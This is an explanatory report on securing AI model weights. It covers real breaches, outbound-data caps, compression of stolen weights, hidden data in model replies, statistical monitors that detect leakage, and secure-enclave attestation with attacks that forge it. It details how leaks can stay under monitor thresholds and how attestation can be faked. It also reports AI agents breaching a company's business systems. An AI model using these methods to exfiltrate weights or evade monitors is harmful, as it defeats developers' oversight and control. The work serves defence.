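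Fireworks, a Californian company with more than 10,000 customers, runs openly released models for other businesses and provides tools for adapting them. On 6 October 2026, it found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. Its first bulletin appeared on 9 October, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the bulletin described access to passwords and keys that a limited number of customers had stored for testing jobs. Fireworks then had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or the traffic to and from their models.

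A month later, in an update on 9 November, Fireworks disclosed that the intruder had also reached datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. Investigators from the security firm Palo Alto Networks had been working on the case in the meantime. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's wording as "secrets, datasets and incomplete models".

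The update also described a second intrusion, in which attackers compromised a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. On 24 October they used that access to run their own program on the company's development machines, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Claims Journal that the breach included tens of thousands of files. The intruders entered through research machines and an outside supplier, two of the less prominent places where copies of weights are kept.

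"Incomplete" could mean that a model was unfinished, such as a mid-training checkpoint, or that the intruder reached only some pieces of a finished one. An unfinished model may work quite well, but a partial file normally won't run. If a customer had adapted an openly released model, though, an intruder might be able to fill some of the gaps from the public version. An intruder could also reach a file without taking away a usable copy. The most cautious reading is that intruders reached some customers' weights and that their gain was probably modest, since much of what Fireworks hosts is built on models that anyone can download.

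The thieves seem to have wanted computing time on somebody else's chips and come across the weights along the way. Fireworks linked the activity to a financially motivated group engaged in "LLMjacking", or hijacking a company's access to AI models and reselling it while the victim pays the bill. In other LLMjacking cases, investigators at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

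An estimate of what intruders have taken can change within days. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion, a maker of office software, that intruders had accessed a small set of its data, which turned out to be artificial test material. By 6 November it seemed that customer data might be involved. The final list, which arrived on 8 November, included transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). By then Notion had disconnected from Fireworks and deleted everything it kept there, which protected its data from further intrusions but could not affect what the intruders already had.

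Fireworks discovered the breach through the misuse of credentials and learned about the weights only from the investigation that followed. Uber, another customer, had alerts on the cloud storage it had built for its supplier, but they never went off because the intruder used the supplier's valid credentials, which can make theft look like normal access to an automatic alarm.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

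Two other incidents in the autumn of 2026 involved leading developers, though neither company reported a loss of weights. On or around 30 September, OpenAI discovered a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Radar Digital's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room* (2026) reports that the device was plugged into the back of a television and that its contents were encrypted. On 9 October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, who has pleaded not guilty. Officials believe the device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

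The same month, researchers at the security startup Cathedral reported that their AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours through another company's software and reached internal messages and salary records. In *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), eSecurity Planet reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that affected some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its programme for outside security testers. Cathedral said it had followed accepted research standards.

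It is to Anthropic's credit that an intruder in its business systems did not reach its models, since separating the two is a basic protection. But Cathedral's researchers had a reason to publicise what they had done that a spy would not have had. The OpenAI case, if the charge is true, would also be an example of the insider threat that RAND's experts worried about, although a microphone in a meeting room would not give anyone a copy of the weights.

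### What the record cannot show

Every incident above became public because someone published the files, used stolen access in ways that drew attention, left a device behind or announced the intrusion. Someone who quietly copies weights and keeps them does none of these things, so a count of known incidents would miss them.

How reassuring the short list of known losses is depends on how often a theft would come to light. If each theft becomes public with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that *N* thefts all stay secret is

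(1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Suppose there have been five such thefts. If half of all thefts become public, the chance that we would have heard of none is about 3%, so not having heard of any would be good evidence against there having been five. If only one in ten becomes public, the chance is 59%, and not having heard of any is very weak evidence. Nobody knows the fraction that becomes public, *q*, but it is probably low for the most capable attackers. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them.

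Companies also keep some incidents secret. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of discussions about its technology, but did not get into the systems where it builds its models. Executives told employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and, they believed, had no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of it more than a year later from the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024).

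A rival's sudden progress is not a reliable sign of theft either. A competitor whose model closely resembles another company's may have copied the weights, trained on the other model's published answers, or reached the same result independently.

A case at Google gives some idea of how long an insider's copying can go undetected. According to the Justice Department's indictment of March 2024, a Google engineer began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022, and copied more than 500 over about a year. Google found the uploads only in December 2023, when it searched his past network activity after learning that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese startup.

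## Limiting and monitoring the data that leaves a data centre

The Google engineer copied documents, which are small enough to go unnoticed in a company's ordinary traffic. A model's weights are far larger, so an outbound data limit, which caps how much data can leave a data centre, can slow their theft even if an intruder controls every computer inside. Ideally, hardware enforces the cap so that no software in the building can override it. The file's size then provides some of the protection that a bomb's physical weight gave the AEC, because removal is slow enough for guards to notice.

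The time a thief needs is

time = size of the file ÷ covertly usable rate

where the covertly usable rate is the part of the outbound flow that the thief can fill with stolen data without anyone noticing. At 100 kilobytes a second, the example model takes

10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ 10<sup>5</sup> bytes per second = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds

or about 116 days, compared with 13 minutes over an uncapped 10-gigabit connection. If 100 kilobytes a second is the cap on all traffic and the thief can use only a tenth of it, the theft takes more than three years.

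*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever their method. Although a custodian can't count the copies of a file, metering the data that leaves restores a little of the oversight that copying takes away. If a meter on the cable shows that 50 gigabytes have left since a terabyte of weights arrived, the custodian knows that nobody has taken the full set by that route, even without knowing who attacked or which software was faulty.

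When an operator runs the model but a separate custodian controls the building and its cables, a cap on outgoing data gives the custodian time to end the operator's use of the model before the operator can get a copy out.

Delay helps only if somebody is watching. Suppose guards have the same chance *p* of discovering a theft on each day that it lasts. The thief then finishes a theft of *T* days undiscovered with probability

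(1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>

A thief who needs 116 days to copy the weights out succeeds 31% of the time if the daily chance of discovery is 1%, and 89% of the time if it is 0.1%. A cap on outbound data therefore mostly postpones the loss when monitoring is poor.

### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed design built around such a cap. It is a first draft, published in March by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but no company has to follow the standard.

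The draft puts a developer's most sensitive work on a network with no internet connection. The weights of the most capable models stay in smaller isolated zones within that network. These zones, called Weight Enclaves in the draft, are groups of machines, not the secure enclaves inside a processor. Whether a zone should be a rack, a room or a whole building is still undecided. The zones contain only systems that have to read the weights, such as those that train the model, run it or study its internal workings. Researchers work in the wider network and send requests to the zones.

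Hardware at the edge of each zone limits how fast data can leave. Developers would also monitor the traffic for hidden data, but the cap should hold even if the monitoring fails. The draft gives no figure for the cap. Each developer would choose a rate low enough that stealing its model would take too long to be worthwhile, so the 100 kilobytes a second used here is only an illustration.

Each zone must fit inside a single facility, and zones at different sites must not have a direct network connection. Sending a model to a second data centre over a network would exceed the cap, so a developer has to send it on encrypted drives under guard. This brings back part of the AEC's routine, because somebody again signs for a physical object that will be missing if it is stolen.

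The rule makes it hard to train one model across several sites, because the data centres have to keep exchanging the changes each has calculated for the weights. There is one change for every weight, so without compression each exchange for the example model is about as large as the model itself. An exchange would take 116 days under the cap, and ordinary training needs one at every step. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be impossible under their rule, though they speculate that some kinds could work if couriers carried the changes between sites once a day. They also leave open whether any long-distance link can be made safe against the most capable states, and ask for evidence and ideas. A developer whose next model needs more chips than one site can power would have to choose between following the rule and training the model.

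### Are the weights really larger than the output?

A cap is practical only if the weights are much larger than everything that legitimately has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that a developer needs other controls if it fails. It probably holds in the case they focus on most, a company whose models do AI research internally, because a month of that work might produce a few pages of conclusions. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before results leave the zone, or sending out only an experiment plan for weaker models to carry out.

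A public service is a harder case, because it has to send replies to millions of people. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that a cap on uploads might work even there, because a developer that expected a model to write vastly more text than it had read in training would usually do better to spend more on training. The essay concluded that the lifetime output of a company's best model would probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and that compression might close the gap. It gave a cap about a 25% chance of cheaply ruling out theft over the network, and upload limits about a 60% chance of at least being a useful defence.

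The essay also cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. That is roughly 600 gigabytes of plain text, so two days of output would equal the size of the example model. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second would allow less than 9 gigabytes a day, about a seventieth of OpenAI's output.

Text compresses well, however, if both ends of the cable have the same language model. The sender and receiver each keep a copy of a weaker model whose loss the developer can accept. That model predicts each next token, and the sender transmits only enough to correct the predictions. With versions of the weaker model adapted to different topics, Rinberg and colleagues reduced chatbot text to about a tenth of its size as a plain list of tokens. When they first had the strong model rewrite its answers concisely, the result was between 3% and 4% of the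 original size. At 3.4%, all of OpenAI's output in early 2024 would have needed about 109 kilobytes a second, close to the illustrative cap. But the 3.4% comes from competition mathematics, where long solutions can be shortened a lot, and usage has grown enormously since 2024. If a service needs ten times the cap, a thief who can use all of that bandwidth needs only 12 days to copy the weights.

In a more extreme test by the same researchers, a small model outside the boundary drafted an answer and sent the strong model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits came out per answer. At that rate, a billion answers a day need less than 15 kilobytes a second. Of the problems that the strong model could solve and the small model had initially failed, the small model then solved between 23% and 72% on easier tests and between 7% and 38% on harder ones.

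These results overstate how well the method works. Much of the improvement also appeared when the small model answered its own questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 19% that way and 23% with the strong model's help. The strong model also had access to the correct answer when it replied, which it would not have with a real customer. Ten-bit answers are therefore not yet a substitute for sending text, but they are an option for a model so dangerous that its owner accepts a much worse service.

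### Shrinking the weights

Companies compress models to run them cheaply, and a thief can compress one further to steal it. The company's version has to work immediately and fast, but a thief can repair a damaged copy later by retraining it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how far this can go. They cut Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training text. It scored 54.9% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% before. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6%, about what guessing would give, so the retraining alone did not produce the compressed model's score.

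The example model already uses only 8 bits per parameter, so a thief would gain less than the paper's headline figure of 16 to 100 times, though the gain would still be large.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the example model | Time at 100 kilobytes a second | Evidence that the copy would be useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 116 days | It is the original |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 58 days | Companies commonly run models at this precision |
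| 1.15 | 144 gigabytes | 17 days | A 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 1.6 points |
| 0.1 | 12.5 gigabytes | 35 hours | The compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed close to the originals |

The evidence gets weaker down the table. Qwen2-7B, a somewhat larger model, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, though it had only a twentieth as much retraining. For the last row, Brown and colleagues compared the numbers in the files but did not fully test what the compressed model could do. They see signs that larger models compress better, which would make their weights harder to guard, but they tested nothing near a trillion parameters. A thief would also have to compress the weights on the victim's machines, where somebody might notice the extra work.

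A prudent custodian would base the cap on outgoing data on the size of the smallest useful copy of the weights, not the size of the stored file, and would compare the measured outflow with the same figure. If a useful copy takes up 144 gigabytes, an outflow of 50 gigabytes is too small to include one, but an outflow of 200 gigabytes could. Making the weights harder to compress helps little. When Brown and colleagues retrained a model for this purpose, its compressed size rose by only 3% to 10%.

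The kind of output a service sends affects how quickly a model can leak at least as much as compression does. Brown and colleagues imagine a thief who has 200,000 accounts on a popular service and hides stolen data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. If each account gets ten pages of text a day, their figures imply that a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each would take about 16 years to leak, or six months if compressed by a factor of 32. If each account also gets one picture a day, the times fall to about four months uncompressed and less than four days compressed. With live video, even the uncompressed model would leak in hours. Brown and colleagues suggest putting the systems that make pictures and sound outside the boundary, so that only the language model's text has to cross it.

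### Data hidden in ordinary replies

No developer can set the cap on outgoing data to zero, because customers need their replies. An intruder who controls the machines that write those replies can hide stolen data in them, a practice known as steganography. Replies from language models can hold a lot of hidden data because the models choose tokens partly at random. A reply might begin with "Certainly" or "Of course", and a reader wouldn't suspect that the choice stood for a 0 or a 1.

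The seemingly random choices follow from a seed, a number that fixes the output of the random number generator. The same model with the same prompt and seed should produce the same reply, so a custodian can repeat the request elsewhere and compare the replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to monitor outgoing data. A gateway records every prompt, reply and seed. A trusted server reruns a random sample of them and calculates, for each token, how likely the model, run correctly, was to pick it. The server can check a finished reply in a single pass, which takes several times less computation than generating it. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

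Machines that haven't been tampered with can still produce different tokens from the same model and input. Computers round the results of their sums, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals, which occasionally changes a close choice between two tokens. In the researchers' experiments, about 2% of tokens could be affected in this way. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in these places, and the number of acceptable tokens at each one limits how much. A choice between two acceptable tokens carries one bit, so if 2% of positions offer that choice and the rest offer none, a thief can hide at most 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with about 17 bits for a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

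The researchers tested four open models of about 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 real users' prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they limited the information a thief could extract to less than 0.5%, which makes a theft more than 200 times slower. In their example, a one-terabyte model that could leak in a day would take over 200 days. The paper gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the calculation works only with gigabytes. These figures are a ceiling on what could leak, and a real thief would probably get less.

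The paper's abstract gives the false-alarm rate for this result as 10<sup>−2</sup>, or one honest token in 100, but its list of contributions gives 10<sup>−2</sup>%, or one in 10,000. In replies of 300 tokens, the first rate would mean three false flags per reply, and the second would mean one in about 33 replies. Even the lower rate produces far too many flags for people to investigate individually, so an operator needs a rule for combining them, which the researchers left to whoever uses the scheme.

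The scheme also requires that the trusted server run its code correctly, that the log be complete, and that the intruder be unable to influence the seeds or predict which replies will be checked. The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, so if a custodian runs it to watch an operator, both have the model. The custodian's server can have a much tighter cap on outgoing data than the operator's, since it only needs to report whether a reply passed, but somebody still has to guard it.

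### Combining weak evidence

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026), Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr worked on the missing rule. Between 41% and 87% of the honest replies in their tests contained at least one mismatch with the rerun, so a single mismatch is little evidence of theft. A steady excess of mismatches in places where rounding should not have mattered reveals a thief.

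Their test works like a gambler who bets that the server is dishonest. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the reply contains a mismatch of the chosen kind and 0 if not, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and *λ* is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier replies. Suppose *q* is 10% and *λ* is 5. A reply with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. If the server is honest, these multipliers average 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If every reply contains a mismatch, the score passes 200 at the fourth reply. The researchers ran seven versions of the score, for closer and less close choices, and raised the alarm when the average score reached 200. If the calibration is sound, honest traffic has at most a 1% chance of setting off the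 alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

The evaluation covered four open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 replies for each setting. One attacker did not know the seed, so it could not tell which choices were close enough to pass as rounding. The test caught this attacker in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model, and never raised an alarm on honest traffic.

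For comparison, they also applied the 2025 paper's method of sorting tokens and raised an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. The alarm went off in 98% to 100% of honest streams and never caught the attacker who lacked the seed. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed that alarm rule, but it shows that a low error rate per token is not enough for a usable alarm. Even with one false flag per 10,000 tokens, a stream of 70,000 tokens would almost certainly contain at least one.

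An attacker who knew the seed did much better, by changing only choices that were nearly tied. On Qwen3-32B the new test still caught every stream that leaked 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none in 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token. That model's honest replies contain more mismatches, which makes an attacker's changes harder to detect. Both it and the other model on which the test performed poorly have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that the design amplifies rounding differences, but four models are too few to be sure. The question matters because many of the largest open models have this design.

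The tested attacks also need an accomplice who receives the probabilities of the most likely tokens with each reply. Some companies' interfaces withhold these probabilities, which defeats this method, but a slower one could still work.

### How long would an unseen leak take?

At 0.03 bits per token, the example model needs

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 0.03 bits per token ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens

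How long that takes depends on how much output the thief controls.

| Output that carries hidden data | Time to leak the example model |
|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens a day (all of OpenAI in early 2024) | 5.5 years |
| 10<sup>12</sup> tokens a day | 9 months |
| 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day | 27 days |
| 4.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day (Google's total in October 2025, if all of it were output) | 6 days |

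Google's figure comes from its statement that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. That total covers many models and includes the text they read, which carries no data out, so the output of any one model was much smaller. The last rows show that a leak too small for the monitor to detect can still be fast enough to matter. A thief who first compresses the model to 1.15 bits per parameter cuts all these times to one seventh.

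The replies also have to reach the thief. If they go to the thief's own accounts at one dollar per million tokens, 2.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens cost about $270 million. The thief can avoid this bill by hiding data in other customers' replies, but then has to collect those replies from people who have no reason to share them. An intruder who controls every server of a large service for weeks also has many chances to make a mistake.

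A cap and a monitor are much stronger together. If each token takes 17 bits to send, a cap of 100 kilobytes a second lets out about 4 billion tokens a day. A thief who hides 0.03 bits in each token would need 180 years to steal the example model. Compressing the replies to 3.4% of their size lets the developer serve about 30 times as many customers through the same cable, but it also gives the thief 30 times as many tokens, which cuts the time to six years. If the thief compresses the weights as well, it falls to about ten months. These figures all assume that a monitor forces the thief to hide the data in genuine-looking replies. Without the monitor, the thief could fill the whole cable with stolen data and finish in 17 days.

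### Ways around the cap

Limiting the traffic on cables doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive in their pocket, and they could remove in minutes what would take 116 days to leak through the cable. Redwood Research therefore imagined a data centre with thick walls and a single entrance. Equipment could go in, but only people could come out, and they would be searched first. Staff would work in groups that watch one another. Several independent devices would measure the traffic on the outgoing cables, which would be too slow to carry a model quickly. In such a building, the limit depends on the honesty of the guards and of whoever installs and adjusts the limiter, and on there being no second cable.

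An effective cap on outgoing data still helps the custodian. To steal the weights, someone would have to enter a particular building, a risk that an intruder working from another country avoids. Guards can also concentrate on one entrance.

Small secrets are harder to protect, because a cap protects only large things. An encryption key is typically 256 bits long and passes through a cable at 100 kilobytes a second in less than a thousandth of a second. It can also easily be leaked through ordinary replies. At 0.03 bits per token, this takes about 8,500 tokens, or some 30 replies of the average length in the tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B. An attacker leaking at that rate could have sent about eight keys during the 250 replies in which the new test detected nothing. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that rates slow enough to hinder the theft of weights don't protect small secrets.

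A thief who can get an encrypted copy of the weights may need to steal only the key to obtain the model. The 2025 monitoring paper gives the example of a thief who copies the encrypted weights from a backup service, where no cap applies, and then takes the key from the main system. The encrypted drives that the SL5 draft uses for large transfers carry the same risk. A developer can reduce it by keeping the keys off any machine that serves customers and by applying the same cap to backups as to the original.

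Finally, an intruder who controls the data centre may not need to take the weights. They can run the model there on the owner's chips and take only its answers. Redwood Research thought this considerably less bad than losing the weights, since the owner can stop it by regaining control of the machines or switching them off. But a custodian must also consider that the intruder could be the operator, in which case the cap on outgoing data leaves them free to use the model for any purpose until somebody cuts the power.

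## Secure enclaves and attestation

A cap on outgoing data slows a thief, but the weights are still readable on the operator's machines. Secure enclaves are meant to hide them even from the operator. The weights arrive encrypted, and the key goes only to a processor that has first produced an attestation, a signed statement of which code and settings it is running. Weights stored only this way are called sealed weights. If sealing works, an operator can run a model without having a readable copy of its weights, because it can't read the memory of its own chips.

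### From power-on to readable weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by a security company and a model developer, describes how a cloud company could run a model without being able to copy it. Details differ between chips, but the sequence is roughly this:

1. The processor starts in a protected state. It checks that its firmware, the lowest layer of software, carries the manufacturer's signature, and it blocks outside access to the protected memory.
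2. As each further layer of software loads, the hardware measures it by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes.
3. The processor puts these measurements in a report and signs it with a private key that is built into the hardware or derived from a secret there.
4. A key service, a separate system that holds the decryption key, checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of approved software.
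5. If they match, the key service encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.
6. The enclave takes in the encrypted weights, decrypts them and runs the model.

The enclave has to decrypt the weights because the chips multiply by the actual numbers. Methods exist for calculating with encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered them too immature for models of this size.

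Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which take their instructions from an ordinary central processor (CPU), so both need protection. With NVIDIA's chips, an enclave on the CPU usually decrypts the weights and then encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU, because an eavesdropper could record the traffic between them. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), programs run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. The GPU also closes the debugging and remote-management channels that a technician could otherwise use to reach a customer's data. Its private signing key is fused into the silicon during manufacture, and no software on the machine can read it, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

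### The key becomes the thing to guard

Once the weights are sealed, it matters much less who copies the file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that a developer may keep the encrypted version somewhere less secure than the enclave, such as ordinary cloud storage. If all 265 stored files in the earlier count were sealed, a thief who copied every one still could not run the model. Only the key and the machines allowed to use it are now scarce, and an inspector can count the machines.

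Sealing also gives two parties power over each other, as divided custody requires. The custodian of the key can refuse to release it, and the operator can withhold machines or cut their power. But NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a single event at startup, so a custodian who withdraws permission may prevent only the next start, while machines already running the model continue. To stop a running model within an hour, the custodian would have to require software that shuts down unless it renews its permission every hour.

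A decryption key is small enough to keep inside one guarded device, but its size also means that a cap on outgoing data would not prevent its theft. The encrypted weights are therefore still worth guarding. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may steal them now and store them until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. Changing the key later would not help, since the old key would still decrypt the stolen copy.

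Much also depends on who runs the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three arrangements:

| Where the key service runs | Main advantage | Who could still get at the weights |
|---|---|---|
| With the cloud company that runs the model | Easy to set up | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the model owner's administrator account |
| On the model owner's own machines | The cloud company has no access to the key service | The model owner, or an intruder on those machines |
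| Inside the enclave itself | The key never leaves the enclave | Whoever can break the enclave or change its software |

In the first arrangement, an administrator can gain access by editing the rule about who may request decryption, without breaking any encryption. The third is the hardest to build, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring it. They also suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a machine needs to load the weights. None of the three restrains a model owner who kept a readable copy before sealing the weights, and in the second the owner can also open the sealed file. Splitting the key among several parties would address the owner's ability to open the sealed file, but not the retained copy.

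### What attestation proves

Reduced to its essentials, an attestation is a digital signature on three numbers:

report = Sign(*m*, *h*, *c*)

Here *m* is the measurement of the software, *h* is the hash of the weights, and *c* is a random number the checker has just chosen, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. If the signature is valid and the numbers match, the checker can conclude that this machine is running this code on weights with this hash.

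Many systems leave out *h*, because the approved software is a general-purpose loader that can run any model. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how to include it. The software, running on an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, measures the model and a task's inputs and outputs, and puts the results in the signed report. An inspector can then check which model a company fine-tuned, or which one answered a question, without seeing the weights. The method added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. Its guarantees assume that nobody tampers with the hardware.

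Attestation relies on the assumption that the signing key has never left the processor. The signature itself proves only that whoever made it had the key, so checkers need that assumption to infer that a genuine processor made it. They also have to trust the manufacturer, which certifies the keys and signs the firmware. A government that could compel the manufacturer to certify a false key could forge an attestation without breaking into any machine.

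Even an accurate attestation report can't prove that no readable copy of the weights exists elsewhere, such as an old checkpoint from training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside an enclave from the start, so that even the developer never has direct access to the weights, or destroying the unencrypted files as soon as the model is sealed. The developer would have to destroy the files itself, and an attestation from the enclave wouldn't show whether it had.

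An attestation report also doesn't show that the approved software is safe. If that software has a flaw that leaks the weights, every machine running it still produces a valid report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all the parties to be able to read the source code. Each party should also compile it and check that they all get the same program, since anyone who compiles it alone could add something. When someone finds a flaw, the key service has to stop accepting the old version, or an attacker can run that version and use the flaw to get the weights. Whoever approves new software still has considerable power.

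### The cost in speed

An operator might reject enclaves if they made a model much slower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, with and without protection. NVIDIA ran a similar test on the later B300.

| Job | Output lost with protection on |
|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four B200s | About 1.5% |
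| Serving the same model on eight B200s | About 3% |
| Serving a smaller model on one B200 with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Serving with standard, unadapted software | 30% to 40% |
| Training on eight B200s | 10% to 13% |
| NVIDIA's test: serving a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s | 1.0% to 7.5% |

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but performance fell by 2% or less in only two of its 14 test settings. Even so, a 7.5% loss is modest for a company that wants to keep its model.

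The calculations run at almost full speed. The delay comes from encrypting everything that passes between chips, including the CPU's instructions to the GPU, each of which takes at least 12 microseconds longer. Unadapted software does so badly because it sends these instructions separately. In one artificial test, sending about 181 instructions separately made each step take 2.4 times as long, while bundling them into one package made it take only 4% longer.

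The one-terabyte example model would fit in the 1.46 terabytes of usable memory on eight B200s. Each GPU can load encrypted data at about 10 gigabytes a second, so loading the model would take about 13 seconds if all eight worked in parallel. Asad and Grunseid did not measure jobs that span several machines. The older Hopper generation did not encrypt traffic between GPUs in the same machine. Blackwell encrypts it for up to eight GPUs, and according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Vera Rubin system puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one protected domain.

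*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that most companies still serve their models without this protection, partly because of an overhead of 10% to 20%. The Blackwell results weaken that reason, but Asad and Grunseid assumed the enclaves were secure and measured only the overhead.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company, disclosed an attack on the enclaves in current server processors. *TEE.fail*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, describes how they placed a device between a server's memory and its motherboard and recorded the encrypted data that passed through. They used second-hand parts and spent less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of the necessary equipment at about $170,000.

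The root cause is that the processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An observer who can't read the data can still recognise repetitions, and with enough of them can work out a secret. Intel chose this compromise so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory on servers. Its earlier enclaves on personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes.

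The researchers obtained an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With it they could sign any report they wanted for software running outside an enclave. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's check while running AI software without protection, by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They didn't need to extract a secret from an NVIDIA chip, because the link between the GPU's report and a particular machine depended on the CPU.

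If the weights were sealed, an attacker could send a forged attestation report to the key service, receive the key and decrypt the file on any computer. The service's log would show an ordinary request from an approved machine. Chuang and colleagues did something close to this with Secret Network, a blockchain whose participating computers all kept the same master key in their enclaves. Breaking one enclave gave them the key to the whole network. A developer could reduce this risk by encrypting each copy of its weights with a different key, but anyone who decrypted one copy would still have the complete model.

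Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, meaning it never promised to stop them. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD, whose processors were also affected, took the same view and planned no fix. There was no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory. NVIDIA had been more ambitious. Two months before the disclosure, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed among its goals preventing devices placed on memory connections from leaking data, but NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect the CPU's memory.

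Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that the attacker needs both physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. An outside thief would have difficulty getting both, but an operator already has them. The chipmakers' exclusion may be reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a reputable cloud company and worries about hackers, but it is much less reasonable for a custodian trying to restrain the operator.

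### AMD's root secret

The second attack needs no physical access. Shen and Qin worked on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with the company's current type of enclave. AMD designed these so that a processor running old, flawed firmware could not pretend to be up to date. Each chip has its own root secret and derives a different signing secret for each firmware version by hashing repeatedly. In simplified form,

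*s*<sub>*v*−1</sub> = Hash(*s*<sub>*v*</sub>)

where *s*<sub>*v*</sub> is the secret for version *v*. Because nobody can run a hash backwards, someone who steals the secret for version 10 can compute those for versions 9, 8 and so on, but not the one for version 11. The chain starts from the root secret, so anyone who has the root can compute them all.

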